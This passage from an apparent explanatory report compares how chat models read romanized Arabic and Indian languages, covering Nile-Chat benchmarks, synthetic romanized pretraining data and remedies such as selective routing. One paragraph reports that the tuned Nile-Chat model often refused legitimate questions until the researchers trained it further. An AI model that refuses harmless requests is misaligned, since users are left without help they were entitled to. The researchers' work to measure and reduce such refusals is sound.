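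Five of the tests exist in both scripts, which gives a rough measure of the script gap. The table compares the largest Nile-Chat model with Google's own chat version of Gemma 3.

| Test | Gemma 3 12B, Arabic script | Gemma 3 12B, Arabizi | Nile-Chat 12B, Arabic script | Nile-Chat 12B, Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing how a passage continues | 49.5% | 37.5% | 64.0% | 53.7% |
| Physical common sense | 65.0% | 53.1% | 70.7% | 65.1% |
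| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 63.5% | 51.2% | 63.5% | 60.0% |
| High-school reading | 41.3% | 31.0% | 48.0% | 41.7% |
| Middle-school reading | 48.9% | 35.3% | 53.1% | 48.9% |

The average gap between Arabic-script and Arabizi scores falls from 12 points for Gemma to 6 for Nile-Chat, and Nile-Chat matches or beats Gemma on every test in Arabic script. Gemma's Arabizi scores on the common-sense and pronoun tests are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the 12-point gap may understate how much understanding it loses in Arabizi.

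The improvement for real users is probably smaller than the one measured in the tests. Claude wrote the Arabizi used to train Nile-Chat and translated the tests into Egyptian Arabic, and it probably converted them to Arabizi too. Nile-Chat may therefore have learned Claude's spelling habits, which could differ from those of Egyptians. The instruction data also appears to include training questions from some of the same benchmarks.

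Shang and colleagues also trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each script and then merged the copies. The merged model uses about half as many parameters per token as the 12B model, but its average Arabizi score was slightly higher (54.1% versus 53.9%).

The training had side effects. After the instruction stage, human evaluators found that the model often refused legitimate questions, mixed English into replies to purely Arabic prompts and ignored requests for a particular length. To reduce the refusals, the researchers trained the model further on safety-related prompts, marking the dataset's original answer as better than the model's own reply. Their benchmarks don't measure refusals, so it is unclear how well this worked. Anyone who trains a model on Arabizi or Hinglish should therefore check afterward that it still answers harmless requests.

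### Making romanized training text

A lab can also include romanized text in pretraining, but the internet may not contain enough of it. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, October 2026) describes a way to generate more. The paper's dataset has about 2.8 trillion tokens, including 225 billion of romanized text in twelve languages.

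The researchers begin with an English document, which the model Gemma-4-31B translates into an Indian language in native script. The same model scores the translation from 0 to 100. If the score is below 75, the model rewrites the translation and scores it again, and the researchers discard any translation that still scores below 75. The model then converts about a tenth of the accepted text to Latin letters and checks the result against the native-script version.

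Translating into native script and then romanizing the result takes one more step than translating straight into romanized text, but when people compared the two, it produced less invented content and left less English untranslated. The model deals with meaning before spelling, and the native-script version makes it easier to check that the meaning was preserved.

The researchers tested the data by continuing to train a Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens, 45 billion of them in Indian languages. For Malayalam, they compared a mixture containing synthetic text in native script with one containing romanized synthetic text. The tests covered Indian exam questions and grade-school math.

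| Training | Exam questions, romanized Malayalam | Math, romanized Malayalam |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 44.3% | 19.6% |
| With native-script synthetic text | 47.0% | 30.1% |
| With romanized synthetic text | 64.4% | 73.1% |

The model trained on the native-script mixture scored 78.5% on the math test in Malayalam script but only 30.1% in Latin letters. Romanized training text raised the Latin-letter score to 73.1%, which is strong evidence that a shortage of such text causes much of the gap. This result also fits Ebing and colleagues' finding that encoders learn about as well from romanized Hindi and Arabic as from the original scripts.

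Some caution is necessary because the two mixtures differed in more than script and the researchers trained only one model on each. The math scoring recognized only the digits 0 to 9, so it may have rejected correct answers in Malayalam numerals, but that can't explain the 17-point gain on the exam questions. A more serious limitation is that a model generated the spellings in the training text, and these vary less than people's own spellings.

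Adding romanized text did little harm to native-script performance. In a separate experiment with twelve languages, the researchers replaced a fifth of the native-script synthetic text with romanized text, and no average native-script score changed by more than 0.6 points. Increasing the total amount of Indian-language text raised one coding score by 12 to 14 points but lowered six of the twelve English measures by at most 2.6 points.

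### Who can apply each remedy

The remedies differ as much in who can use them as in how well they work.

| Remedy | Who can apply it | Cost | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding romanized text to pretraining | A laboratory | Very high, paid once per model | None |
| Fine-tuning on both scripts | A laboratory, or a company using an open model | Moderate to high, paid once per model | None |
| Examples in the prompt | A company, or a user who knows how | More input tokens for every message | Small |
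| Converting every message | A company | A conversion for every message | One extra step for everyone |
| Selective routing | A company | A second call for 16–24% of messages in the triage test | One extra step for those messages |
| Retyping in native script or English | A user | The user's time | Often the longest |

A university or a medium-sized company can afford to fine-tune a model. Shang and colleagues trained Nile-Chat on eight graphics processors, though they also had to pay for Claude's translations and conversions. Activation steering, which helped some models continue text in African American English, costs less than fine-tuning but requires access to the model's internal activity. A company that uses a closed model through its provider can usually change only the input and the prompt.

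Users have the fewest options. They can switch keyboards, dictate the message, write in English, or ask the assistant to restate their question before answering it. The restatement lets them catch a misreading, such as the one that confused trying to conceive with preventing pregnancy. All of these take extra effort, and someone who reads neither the native script nor English can use only some of them.

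For a health service that can't retrain its model, selective routing is the best-supported choice, as long as a person reviews messages that remain unclear. The service should repeat the test whenever it changes models, because one prompt made GPT-4o miss more emergencies but slightly improved Qwen3-80B's results. As models get better at reading romanized text, conversion will fix fewer errors and may introduce more than it removes.
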